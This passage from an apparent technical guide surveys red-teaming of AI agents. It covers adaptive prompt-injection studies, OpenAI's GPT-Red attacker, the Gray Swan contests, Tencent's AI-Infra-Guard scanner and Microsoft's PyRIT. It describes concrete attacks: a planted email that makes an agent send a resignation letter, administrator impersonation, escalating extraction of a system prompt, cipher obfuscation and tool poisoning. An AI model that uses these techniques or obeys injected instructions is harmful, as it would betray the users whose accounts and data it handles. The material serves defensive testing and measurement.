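The gap that Google found between replayed and adaptive attacks is common. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against their defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got success rates above 90% for most of them.

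Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a public fixed set, but an adaptive search against it succeeded over 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant filter tested, still let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

A fixed set of attacks is a misleading test for several reasons. Developers often train or tune a defence on known attacks, then test it on similar ones. People also wrote the attacks in the set to break earlier models. And a real attacker can study the defence. One defence, MELON, relies on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Automated search beat it 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% with it.

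Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't limit the attacker's computing power, and they argue that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of processors isn't secure. Few real attackers may have that much computing power, but Google's $10 attacks suggest that the cost can be much lower, at least against an undefended model. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They also warn that a model used as a judge can be fooled, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

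The two studies aren't independent evidence. Nasr and several of the other researchers worked on both, and Nasr also worked on OpenAI's later attacker.

### OpenAI's attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types in the user's browser, often while the user is logged in to email and other accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker the company built to find prompt injections against this agent before outsiders do.

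Google's methods search for an effective attack text without changing the attacking models, while OpenAI trained its attacker with reinforcement learning. The model gets a reward when its attack succeeds, so it becomes better at writing attacks in general. OpenAI chose this approach because an agent may need dozens of steps to send an email or make a bank transfer, and only the final result shows whether the attack worked.

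While it is still reasoning about an attack, the attacker can also send a draft to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and tries again several times before submitting a final version. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

In the example OpenAI published, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. Later the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, treats its instructions as the user's, and sends the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming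 or in outside reports.

OpenAI trains new versions of the Atlas agent on the attacks that beat it, and had already sent one such version to all Atlas users by the time of the announcement. It also uses the records of successful attacks to find where other safeguards failed, such as the monitoring or the standing safety instructions. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique in the same loop of attack and retraining.

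OpenAI published no attack success rates for Atlas before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the update made it. The company doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully "solved" and compares it to scams aimed at people. It advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow tasks. Anthropic found that people approve almost everything after a while, which weakens the advice to check requests.

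### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described a stronger attacker, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) explains its training in more detail. The attacker and several defending models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection. A defender earns one for resisting the injection and finishing the user's task, so a defender that refused everything would gain nothing.

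The researchers let the attacker edit one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these rules and gave them no reward. Without such limits, the attacker could have learned to win by changing things that no real outsider could reach. The attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attack when it faced only one defender, but learned to look for each defender's particular weakness when it faced many.

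According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. Part of this advantage came from GPT-Red's ability to test drafts on its target before submitting. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the humans when it had one attempt and couldn't test drafts, and much better when it could. They also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

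OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real agent, a vending machine in its office that takes orders over Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live machine. It got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, had a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. In one attack, GPT-Red pretended to be an administrator. Checking the sender's identity outside the model would have stopped it.

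OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted all the human-written attacks in the contest's data set. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, almost 4% succeeded. Google had found a similar but much larger gap between fixed and adaptive tests a year earlier.

OpenAI's later figures are lower still. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were slightly lower against two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares Sol with its successor.

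| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks: success rate per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests: chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker that produced the figures in the upper row. The lower row is a more independent test because its attacks come from contests that the security company Gray Swan ran in the first half of 2026, but they are a fixed set that nobody adapted to Astra. Both rows probably understate what a determined attacker could do. In a product with good access controls, though, many successful injections would cause no harm.

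### What human contests add

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, for $171,800 in prizes. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges made the first decision on each attempt, and experts from the institute could review appeals.

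The contestants carried out more than 62,000 successful attacks and compromised every model. Indirect injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was largest for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These attacks are a risk for a shop whose assistant reads strangers' tickets and can issue refunds.

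The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran them against 19 models. The attacks broke most models in 20% to 60% of the scenarios with one attempt, and in nearly all of them with ten. They also worked on two models that were not in the contest. Attacks that beat more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. Bigger or more capable models were not reliably safer. Since the organisers selected attacks that had already worked, these rates are much higher than a typical attacker's would be. The organisers planned to keep the benchmark private so that developers couldn't train on it.

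Contests can show whether automated attackers are missing something. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the more than 500 people in their online contest collectively succeeded every time. GPT-Red's results nine months later suggest that the best automated attackers are now better than most people at writing an attack for a given scenario. But somebody still has to think of the scenario, and GPT-Red's training always specified where the injection would go and what it should achieve.

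Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that its first competition offered $300,000 for indirect injections, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Before a contest, Gray Swan tests its simulated environments for ways out, and during the contest it watches for agents that try to escape. Contestants can use AI agents, but a person has to direct each one, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

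Attacking agents in these contests also takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did. When the original Arena opened in 2024, the targets were chatbots and the best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to attack agents, which is why the new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates. If the pool keeps shrinking, a model that survives a contest may have faced fewer good attackers than its predecessor did.

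### What a success rate means after many attempts

Attackers rarely stop at one attempt, so a success rate per attempt is easy to misread. As with the shop's regression tests earlier, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. If *p* is 1%, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 18 attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, and after about 330 at GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%.

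The formula also shows how high the true rate could be after a test in which no attack succeeds. If the shop tries 300 injections and all fail, the true rate could still be 1%, because at that rate 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The test therefore rules out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit when none succeeds, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

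All this assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue. If the shop's 300 trials were 30 different tickets run ten times each, it tested only 30 attacks. The trials show that each of those tickets rarely works, but up to about 10% of all such tickets might work reliably, and the test could have missed them all.

An average failure rate can also hide a weak spot. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of failing in each of 100 scenarios, while another always fails in one scenario and never in the other 99. Both average 1%. An attacker who picks one scenario at random and tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of beating the first agent and only a 1% chance of beating the second. But an attacker who tries every scenario once is certain to beat the second agent, and can then repeat the successful attack whenever they like.

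Adaptive attackers break the assumption in a different way, because they use each attempt to improve the next. Shi and colleagues started with a crude injection that worked on 8% of their training conversations and 4% of held-out ones. They randomly changed its capitalization and dropped vowels, keeping the best version each time. After 100 rounds, it worked on 44% of the training conversations and 32% of the held-out ones. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that learned from each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of queries. The formula therefore understates the risk from attackers who get feedback.

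It can also overstate the risk, because the shop might block a customer who sends 100 strange tickets. Google's tests deliberately left out such limits. But the attacker can do most of the practice elsewhere, as GPT-Red did on a simulated vending machine. If the shop uses a widely available model, an attacker can build a rough copy of the assistant, rehearse on it, and send the shop only the tickets that worked.

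Published rates also count different things, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 94.6% for TAP against Gemini 2.5 | Share of conversations in which the single best text worked |
| 84% for GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 | Share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded |
| 27.1% in the 2025 Gray Swan contest | Share of contestants' sessions with indirect injections that succeeded |
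| 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios |
| 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra | Share of single attempts that succeeded |

The contest's success rate depends on the unit counted. Its 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts come to about 3.4%, but the organisers report an overall rate of 12.7% because they counted sessions, which could each include many attempts.

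The two figures for Astra differ for a similar reason, but the unit doesn't explain the whole gap. If the 15 attempts were independent, an 8.5% chance of at least one success would require an average success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, about three times the rate in OpenAI's own test. Gray Swan's attacks are probably harder to resist because the company selected them from contests.

The shop has to multiply the attack success rate it accepts by the number of attacks it expects. At 0.21% per attempt, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one of 1,000 malicious tickets gets an injection through. The refund service's own check on the amount and card would then have to stop the payment.

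## One tool for four layers: Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard

A team that followed all the advice so far would be running a dozen programs. AI-Infra-Guard runs several of the same kinds of test from one web page. It is free, open-source software from Zhuque Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tool works and why each of its four parts uses a different method.

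### A different kind of proof at each layer

The argument starts from what it takes to prove that a flaw exists. An old version number is good evidence that the shop's inference server has a known flaw, but finding out whether the shop's agent will show one customer another customer's order requires talking to the agent.

| Layer | A flaw the shop might have | What proves it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
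| Infrastructure | An inference server that nobody has updated | A recognisable response and a version number | Fixed rules |
| Tools and protocols | An MCP tool that runs a customer's text as a command | An understanding of what the code does | A language model that reads the code |
| Agent behaviour | An agent that reveals other people's orders | What the agent does in conversation | A language model that questions the agent |
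| Model | A model that answers harmful requests in disguise | A success rate over many attempts | Many attack variants and a judge model |

Yang and colleagues recommend the method that needs the fewest resources to supply the proof. A language model could work out which version a server runs, but it would be slower and might give a different answer the next time. Reading the agent's source code can't show how the live agent will respond to a persistent customer.

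The scheme works best for published flaws. No rule could have matched marimo's open terminal before the advisory, even though marimo is infrastructure. AI-Infra-Guard also uses a language model to audit code, but Tencent wrote the audit criteria for MCP servers and agent skills, so neither part covers an undiscovered flaw in an inference server.

### Recognising a server and its version

An infrastructure scan starts from a network address or range of addresses. The scanner requests certain pages from each machine and compares the responses with 107 fingerprint rules, which describe what particular programs look like from outside. The rule for Dify, a platform for building agents, matches if the page title is "Dify" or a hash of the site's icon has a known value.

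Once a rule has identified the program, the scanner makes a second request to find the version. For MLflow, the scanner has to fetch the landing page, then fetch the script file that the page loads and read the version number from it. The scanner then checks the program and version against 1,443 vulnerability rules, which covered 75 programs in June 2026.

A vulnerability rule is usually a comparison, such as "any version before 0.8.0". Ordinary scanners are built for versions of the form 1.2.3, which they compare part by part, but many AI projects don't number their releases that way. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, numbers its builds consecutively. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), builds before b7824 have a flaw that lets a crafted model file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code.

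Suppose the shop still runs a very old build, b999. A scanner that requires three-part versions may stop with an error. One that falls back on alphabetical order treats b999 as newer than the fix, b7824, because 9 comes after 7. AI-Infra-Guard removes the leading letter and compares 999 with 7824 as numbers, so it correctly reports the server as vulnerable.

The scanner converts other unusual versions in similar ways, and some of these conversions can cause errors. It treats `latest` as higher than any number, so if the shop installed "latest" a year ago and the server gives only that word as its version, the scanner will count it as newer than every fix. It also treats 1.0.0rc1, a trial release, as 1.0.0. If the developers fixed a flaw between the trial and the final release, a rule for versions before 1.0.0 will miss the trial release.

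A correct comparison also depends on a correct advisory, and marimo's advisory was incorrect. The fingerprint rules check web responses, so they probably wouldn't detect the exposed ZeroMQ sockets behind the copied flaws in inference servers. The scanner could warn about those flaws only if it recognised the server and had a rule for it.

The rule set has grown quickly. Cankurt's *AI-Infra-Guard* gives 130 programs and 1,888 rules for the July release, and NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026) lists an August update of the project's CVE count to "2000+". These totals measure size, not effectiveness, as Yang and colleagues point out about their own. In July the developers removed four rules that had no matching fingerprint, according to NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.5.0* (2026). They also corrected program names that didn't match the fingerprints' spelling or capitalization. Before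 these fixes, the affected rules presumably counted towards the total without producing any warnings.

### Verified, version-based and inferred findings

Yang and colleagues sort infrastructure findings into three grades, according to the strength of the evidence.

A verified finding means the scanner requested something dangerous and got it. For example, it requests a `.env` file from a server and reports a leak only if the response contains what looks like a real password or key. Such a finding is close to proof, and the shop should deal with it the same day.

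A version-based finding means the server's version falls in the range an advisory lists. It shows that the flawed code is installed, but an attacker may not be able to reach it. For example, a company could get a warning about vLLM's old engine even if it has never switched that engine on.

An inferred finding is based only on which program is running. In the June rule set, 87 of the 1,443 rules had no version condition, either because the flaw affected every version or because nobody had published the details. The scanner also relies on the program's identity alone when it can't find a version. A llama.cpp server that hides its build number would get a warning for every llama.cpp flaw in the rules, including those its owner had already fixed.

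Yang and colleagues chose this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a flaw. But they also claim "near-zero false positives" for the infrastructure rules. That is plausible for verified findings but can't hold for inferred ones, so a team should check a finding's grade before its severity.

Tencent's *A.I.G*, the project's main page, dates its rule for detecting the malicious LiteLLM releases to 25 March, one day after they reached PyPI. PyPI had already quarantined the releases, so the rule was mainly useful for finding machines that had installed one. The owners of those machines would still have had to replace every credential on them.

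### Auditing MCP servers with written criteria

An MCP server gives each tool a name and a description, and the agent's model reads the description to decide when to use the tool. An attacker who controls the description can put instructions for the model in it, which is called tool poisoning. For example, the description of a parcel-lookup tool might include an instruction to send the customer's address with every call. A conventional code scanner has no rule for this because the description is ordinary text.

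If the server's source code is available, the audit runs in three stages. A language model first works out what the project does, then searches the code for flaws, and finally reviews its findings to remove false alarms. The model can open and search files, trace a suspected flaw across files, and summarise its earlier notes when the project is too big to hold in memory at once.

The audit's ten rules are written instructions, an approach Yang and colleagues call "Prompt-as-Rule". They cover flaws such as command injection, credential theft and poisoned tools. Each rule defines a flaw, describes code that suggests it, and lists cases the model should not report. The command injection rule, for example, covers text that arrives over the network and ends up in a function that runs commands. It excludes commands built from options the user typed when starting the program.

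Much of each rule consists of such exclusions, because language models tend to report too much. The main exclusion instructs the model to drop or downgrade flaws that an attacker can't trigger over the network. But many MCP servers run on a developer's own laptop, where only the agent can call them. An attacker could still reach such a server by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and the audit might dismiss the flaw as local.

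When the source code isn't available, the auditor connects to the running server, lists its tools, sends them test inputs and examines the results. For a database attack, the finding counts only if the response contains something like the database's contents. The attack text in the test input isn't evidence, since the auditor wrote it, and the rules exclude a tool that merely repeats the input.

### Instructions aimed at the auditor

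An auditor that reads untrusted code can be attacked through indirect prompt injection. An attacker could leave a comment in a malicious MCP server telling any language model that the code has already passed review. Yang and colleagues protect the auditor in two ways.

The first is a set of standing instructions. They tell the model to treat files and tool responses as data and never to follow instructions in them, including instructions to drop a finding or end the audit. The second is in the program around the model. When the model reads something, the program adds it to the record as material for analysis, which can't create new tasks or end the audit. The function that opens files also refuses any path outside the project under audit, so a hijacked auditor can't use it to read the shop's passwords.

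The standing instructions are the weaker protection. They resemble Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues almost always beat with an adaptive search. The program's restrictions don't depend on the model's judgement, but a persuasive comment might still convince the model that a dangerous function is harmless, and the report would then list no flaw.

The limit on file paths also covers only one of the source-code auditor's tools. The auditor can run shell commands too, mainly to search for text, and *Securing the AI Agent* describes no similar limit on those. IBM's testers broke out of the GitHub assistant through a tool like this. A careful team would run the auditor in a container that holds no secrets and can connect only to the model provider.

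### Auditing agent skills

Skills, the add-on packages for agents such as OpenClaw, need a different check because the main concern is usually whether a skill's behavior matches its stated purpose. For example, reading a password file is normal for a settings manager but alarming for a weather skill.

AI-Infra-Guard first searches a skill's files for warning signs, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. It passes these leads to a language model, which reads the relevant files, compares the skill's behaviour with its stated purpose, and labels the skill normal, suspicious or malicious. The scanner never runs the skill, but it does check web addresses and files against Tencent's data on known threats.

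To measure how well this works, the lab built SkillTrustBench, a test set of 5,520 cases, with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) describes starting with 62,652 public skills, cleaning and sampling them, and inserting attacks into some. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, count 2,863 malicious and 1,643 harmless skills in SkillTrustBench. The remaining 1,000 or so are presumably the suspicious ones.

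The published scores come from a much smaller sample of 556 cases, of which 285 are malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*. The scoring is also loose because it merges "malicious" and "suspicious" into one risky class, so a scanner that labels a password-stealing skill only suspicious gets full credit.

Yang and colleagues ran the same scanner with nine language models. The table shows results for five of them, with the reported percentages converted into counts that fit the 556 cases exactly.

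| Language model | Risky skills caught, of 390 | Normal skills flagged, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 389 (99.7%) | 11 (6.6%) |
| GLM 5.1 | 389 (99.7%) | 12 (7.2%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 376 (96.4%) | 2 (1.2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 375 (96.2%) | 5 (3.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 386 (99.0%) | 31 (18.7%) |

First and second place differ by one false alarm. The choice of model affects false alarms far more than missed attacks. Because the test included only 166 normal skills, Gemini's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%.

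### An independent test of the skill scanner

The same lab wrote the scanner and the benchmark, so an outside test is worth more. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested AI-Infra-Guard on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub, a large skill marketplace. They treated the popular skills as harmless and generated most of the malicious ones automatically. They kept a generated skill only if its attack worked when a real coding agent ran it in a sandbox, or if a judge model detected that its hidden instructions took effect or that the agent refused them.

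With GPT-5.4-mini as its language model, the scanner caught 86.6% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 15.5% of the harmless ones (620). It caught 99.2% of the skills that attacked through code but only 74.8% of those that attacked through written instructions. It caught 35.8% of the skills whose instructions made the agent slip false or biased content into its answers. These are hard for any scanner to detect because harmless skills also tell the agent what to write.

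Guo and colleagues used a small model, which probably explains part of the gap between this test and Tencent's. GPT-5.5 also raised the most false alarms in Tencent's own table. Some of the popular skills may also have deserved a "suspicious" label, although nobody meant them to do harm.

Guo and colleagues cite a survey in which the security company Snyk confirmed malicious code in 76 of 3,984 ClawHub skills, or about 2%. At that rate, a marketplace of 10,000 skills would contain about 200 malicious ones.

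| Rates from | Malicious skills caught, of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's test with Claude Opus 4.6 | 199 | About 650 |
| Tencent's test with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 193 | About 120 |
| Guo and colleagues' test with GPT-5.4-mini | 173 | About 1,520 |

Even at Claude's rates, more than three in four warnings would be false. Tencent's ranking doesn't reflect this because 70% of its test cases are risky, so a model can score well by catching them, and false alarms barely lower its score.

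In the independent test, the rival scanner from Sentry caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 harmless ones, while Snyk's flagged only 82 harmless ones but missed more than 70% of the malicious skills. Tencent Zhuque Lab also cites a comparison of three scanning methods on 67,453 ClawHub skills, in which 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one method. Running a second scanner would therefore add many warnings but resolve few of them.

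Scores on one collection of skills may not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on skills from some sources and tested them on skills from others. The best one still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. AI-Infra-Guard doesn't learn from examples in this way, but its developers adjust its instructions after mistakes, and they don't say whether those mistakes included cases from their own benchmark.

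An attacker may be able to get past the skill scanner without fooling the language model. OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026) records that the scanner skipped compiled Python files, so a skill with harmless source code and malicious compiled code could pass as safe. The record is inconsistent about which release contains the fix.

*Securing the AI Agent* reports accuracy figures only for AI-Infra-Guard's skill scanner. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the server rules are wrong, how many real flaws the MCP auditor finds or misses, or how often the agent tests give the wrong verdict. They also don't compare the judge model's decisions with human decisions or report any attempt to attack the auditor with hidden instructions.

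### Questioning a running agent

To test an agent, AI-Infra-Guard talks to it as a customer would. One language model first finds out what the agent can do. Four others then each try a different attack at the same time: getting it to leak data, misusing its tools, planting instructions in a document, and asking for things the customer has no right to. A final stage reviews the findings.

Each exchange with a commercial agent costs money, so the tester starts with mild requests and escalates only after a refusal. It first asks the agent directly for its standing instructions. If that fails, it pretends to be an auditor, and then it asks for the text in an encoded form. It stops as soon as one attempt works. If the agent has no tool for reading documents, the tester sends at most one light probe.

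Some of the tests can be judged by searching the agent's reply for planted text. In one, the tester asks the agent to open a web page that contains a unique code. If the code appears in the reply, the agent must have fetched the page. In another, a document contains a hidden instruction to end the reply with a fixed phrase, like the penguin fact in the kettle ticket.

These checks show only what they directly test. A shop's AI assistant that is supposed to read web pages will fetch the tester's page too, so its engineers should test with an internal address that it must never reach. The document test pastes the document into the chat, so it can show that the model obeys hidden instructions, but not that a stranger could get a document to the agent.

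A leak of the agent's standing instructions is harder to confirm, because a model can invent convincing ones. The shop could put a fake password in the instructions of a test copy, and any reply containing it would prove the leak. Attempts to see other customers' data need similar preparation, with invented customers whose orders the tester would recognise.

The tester also sees only the agent's replies. If a hidden instruction made the agent e-mail an order list to a stranger and then answer the customer politely, the conversation would look normal. OWASP's sample test avoids this problem by checking whether the tool ran, which requires access to the agent's logs.

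A clean result means little without a count of attempts, as with the shop's regression tests, but Yang and colleagues use statistics only for the model layer. Stopping at the first success also leaves the team without a success rate to compare against after a fix.

### Many attacks on the model

The last part tests whether the model can be made to give harmful answers, using an attack model and a judge. It takes about 7,250 harmful requests from sixteen collections and changes each one in various ways before sending it.

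There are around seventy mechanical ways to encode or disguise a text, from old ciphers to invisible characters. They take almost no compute, and they work if the target model learned to refuse harmful requests in plain language but can still read encoded ones. Other methods need the attack model, which may wrap a request in a story, or approach the subject over several turns and return to an earlier point in the conversation when the target refuses. The collection also includes the tree search that Google used against Gemini.

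The output is an attack success rate for each kind of harm and each kind of attack. Yang and colleagues say that these rates allow direct comparisons between models, but such comparisons are fair only when everything else stays the same. For example, one method sends many slightly altered copies of a request and counts a success as soon as the model doesn't refuse one, so its rate rises with the number of copies. Two of the sixteen collections supply 74% of the requests, so an average over all requests would mostly reflect those two and could hide a weakness in a small set, such as the 116 requests about weapons of mass destruction.

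### Compared with garak and promptfoo

Two other open-source tools overlap with the last two layers. garak probes language models for known weaknesses, and promptfoo evaluates and attacks models and the applications built on them. Yang and colleagues compare the tools' coverage.

| What the tool tests | AI-Infra-Guard | garak | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running servers and their versions | Yes | No | No |
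| MCP servers | Yes | No | No |
| Agent skills | Yes | No | No |
| Running agents | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | Partly | Yes |

PyRIT, Microsoft's attack toolkit, gets the same marks as promptfoo. Tencent chose the rows and awarded the marks in June 2026, and a "yes" doesn't measure quality. AI-Infra-Guard had at least three more releases by the end of August, so a team choosing in late 2026 should check the current features of every tool compared.

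A team that only wants to attack a chatbot gains little from the wider coverage. The shop would gain more because it has servers, MCP tools and an agent to check. But it would still need other tests for much of its stack. *Securing the AI Agent* describes no check for code hidden in a pickle file or for a pipeline step that can read publishing credentials.

### A scanner without a login

AI-Infra-Guard's own web page has no login, though its infrastructure scanner treats an AI service that answers without one as a serious exposure. Tencent warns on the project's page that the platform is for internal use and "should not be deployed on public networks". The warning still applied in November 2026, according to Cankurt.

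The platform would be valuable to an intruder because it holds the results of past scans, which amount to a list of the company's unfixed flaws, and the keys for the language models it uses and tests. An intruder could also start new scans from inside the company's network. A flaw in the part of version 4.0 that returns scan details has already let outsiders read some of this kind of information remotely, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5585* (2026).

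Tencent's recommended installation method also downloads a script from GitHub and runs it immediately, which is one of the warning signs the skill scanner looks for. The shop could instead use a fixed version of the prebuilt container images, run them on a separate machine, and put its own login in front of the web page.

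## Microsoft's programme: turning findings into repeatable tests

A scan with AI-Infra-Guard produces a list of flaws, which someone then has to fix and keep from returning. Microsoft set up an AI Red Team in 2018 to find flaws in its own products, and in May 2026 it released RAMPART, a tool that engineers can use to turn the team's findings into tests that run on every change. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's method after more than 80 operations.

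### How the team works

The team grew out of Microsoft's existing red teams. At first it looked for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. After Microsoft began adding chatbots to its products in 2023, the team also increasingly tested for harmful content, using definitions of harm it works out with the company's Office of Responsible AI. When neither the testers nor a judge model can assess how dangerous an answer is, as often happens in medicine or weapons research, the testers ask a specialist.

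The review doesn't explain how Microsoft chooses which products to test. The products range from single features to frontier models, according to Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*.

When testing a product, the team starts with the harm that could result and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model is riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. A small model may be unable to read base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, so testing it with attacks hidden in base64 would waste time.

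The attacks are mostly simple, but the team often combines several. In one operation, the testers wrote prompts in a language that is rare in training data and got the system to reveal the names of its internal Python functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

The team records every finding in the same form, whether the fault is in the model or in ordinary software. Two of the five published cases show how these faults differ.

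| Part of the record | Video-processing service | Model that reads pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An attacker | An attacker |
| Procedure | Scan the services the product uses, upload a crafted video file, read internal details in the reply | Write a forbidden request on a picture and send it to the model |
| Weakness | Server-side request forgery in an outdated component | Too little safety training |
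| Impact | Access to internal resources | Text that could help someone break the law |

The team also labels each step with a code from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods. The actor doesn't have to be hostile, and in other cases the team played a chatbot user in distress or an ordinary person asking for a picture of a secretary and a boss.

The flaw in the video service came from an old version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video, and had nothing to do with AI. The testers uploaded an m3u8 file, a playlist that tells a program where to find the pieces of a video, and this made the service send requests to internal addresses. No prompt would have revealed the flaw, but checking the installed version of FFmpeg might have.

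The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The isolation is the more durable fix because it would also contain future request forgery flaws in FFmpeg.

The red team only finds flaws. Product teams have the staff and budget to fix them, and the red team may then attack again. Microsoft ran several such rounds on its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds because a fix can create a new weakness. But they don't report how many findings the product teams fixed or how long that took, so their review is better evidence of how flaws arise than of how well the programme removes them.

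Engineers can usually reproduce a conventional flaw, so it is fairly easy to hand over to them. A single harmful reply from a model is much less useful to them because it doesn't show how often the model would reply that way. In the case of the secretary and the boss, the testers therefore sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and labelled the people's genders by hand.

### The parts of PyRIT

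That repetition was slow, and the number of products kept growing. The team wrote PyRIT, an open-source toolkit, to automate much of the work. Microsoft designed the toolkit's parts to be interchangeable, so testers can use the same attack on several products or try several attacks on one.

| Part | What it does | In a test of the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies goals and prompts | The goal of getting another customer's order |
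| Converter | Changes the form of a prompt | Translates it, or puts it in a Word document |
| Target | Receives the prompt | A test copy of the assistant |
| Attack strategy | Decides what to send next and when to stop | Starts with harmless questions and becomes bolder |
| Scorer | Judges the reply | Checks whether it contains the order |
| Memory | Stores prompts, replies and scores | Lets an engineer reread the conversation |

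A target can also be a place where the agent looks for information. To test an indirect injection, PyRIT can write a document to a storage account, then prompt the assistant that reads from that account.

The scorer affects the attack as well as the result. In a multi-turn attack, the conversation ends as soon as the scorer returns "true" (Microsoft, 2026). A false positive therefore stops the attack before it has worked, while a false negative lets it continue and may lead to a recorded failure.

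Microsoft has since built PyRIT into a testing service on its Foundry platform, which customers can use on their own models and agents. Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* describes a newer PyRIT mode that usually picks the technique with the best record so far, sometimes tries a random one, and stops at the first success. This saves money but, as with AI-Infra-Guard's agent tests, does not give the team a reliable success rate.

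### How well PyRIT tests agents

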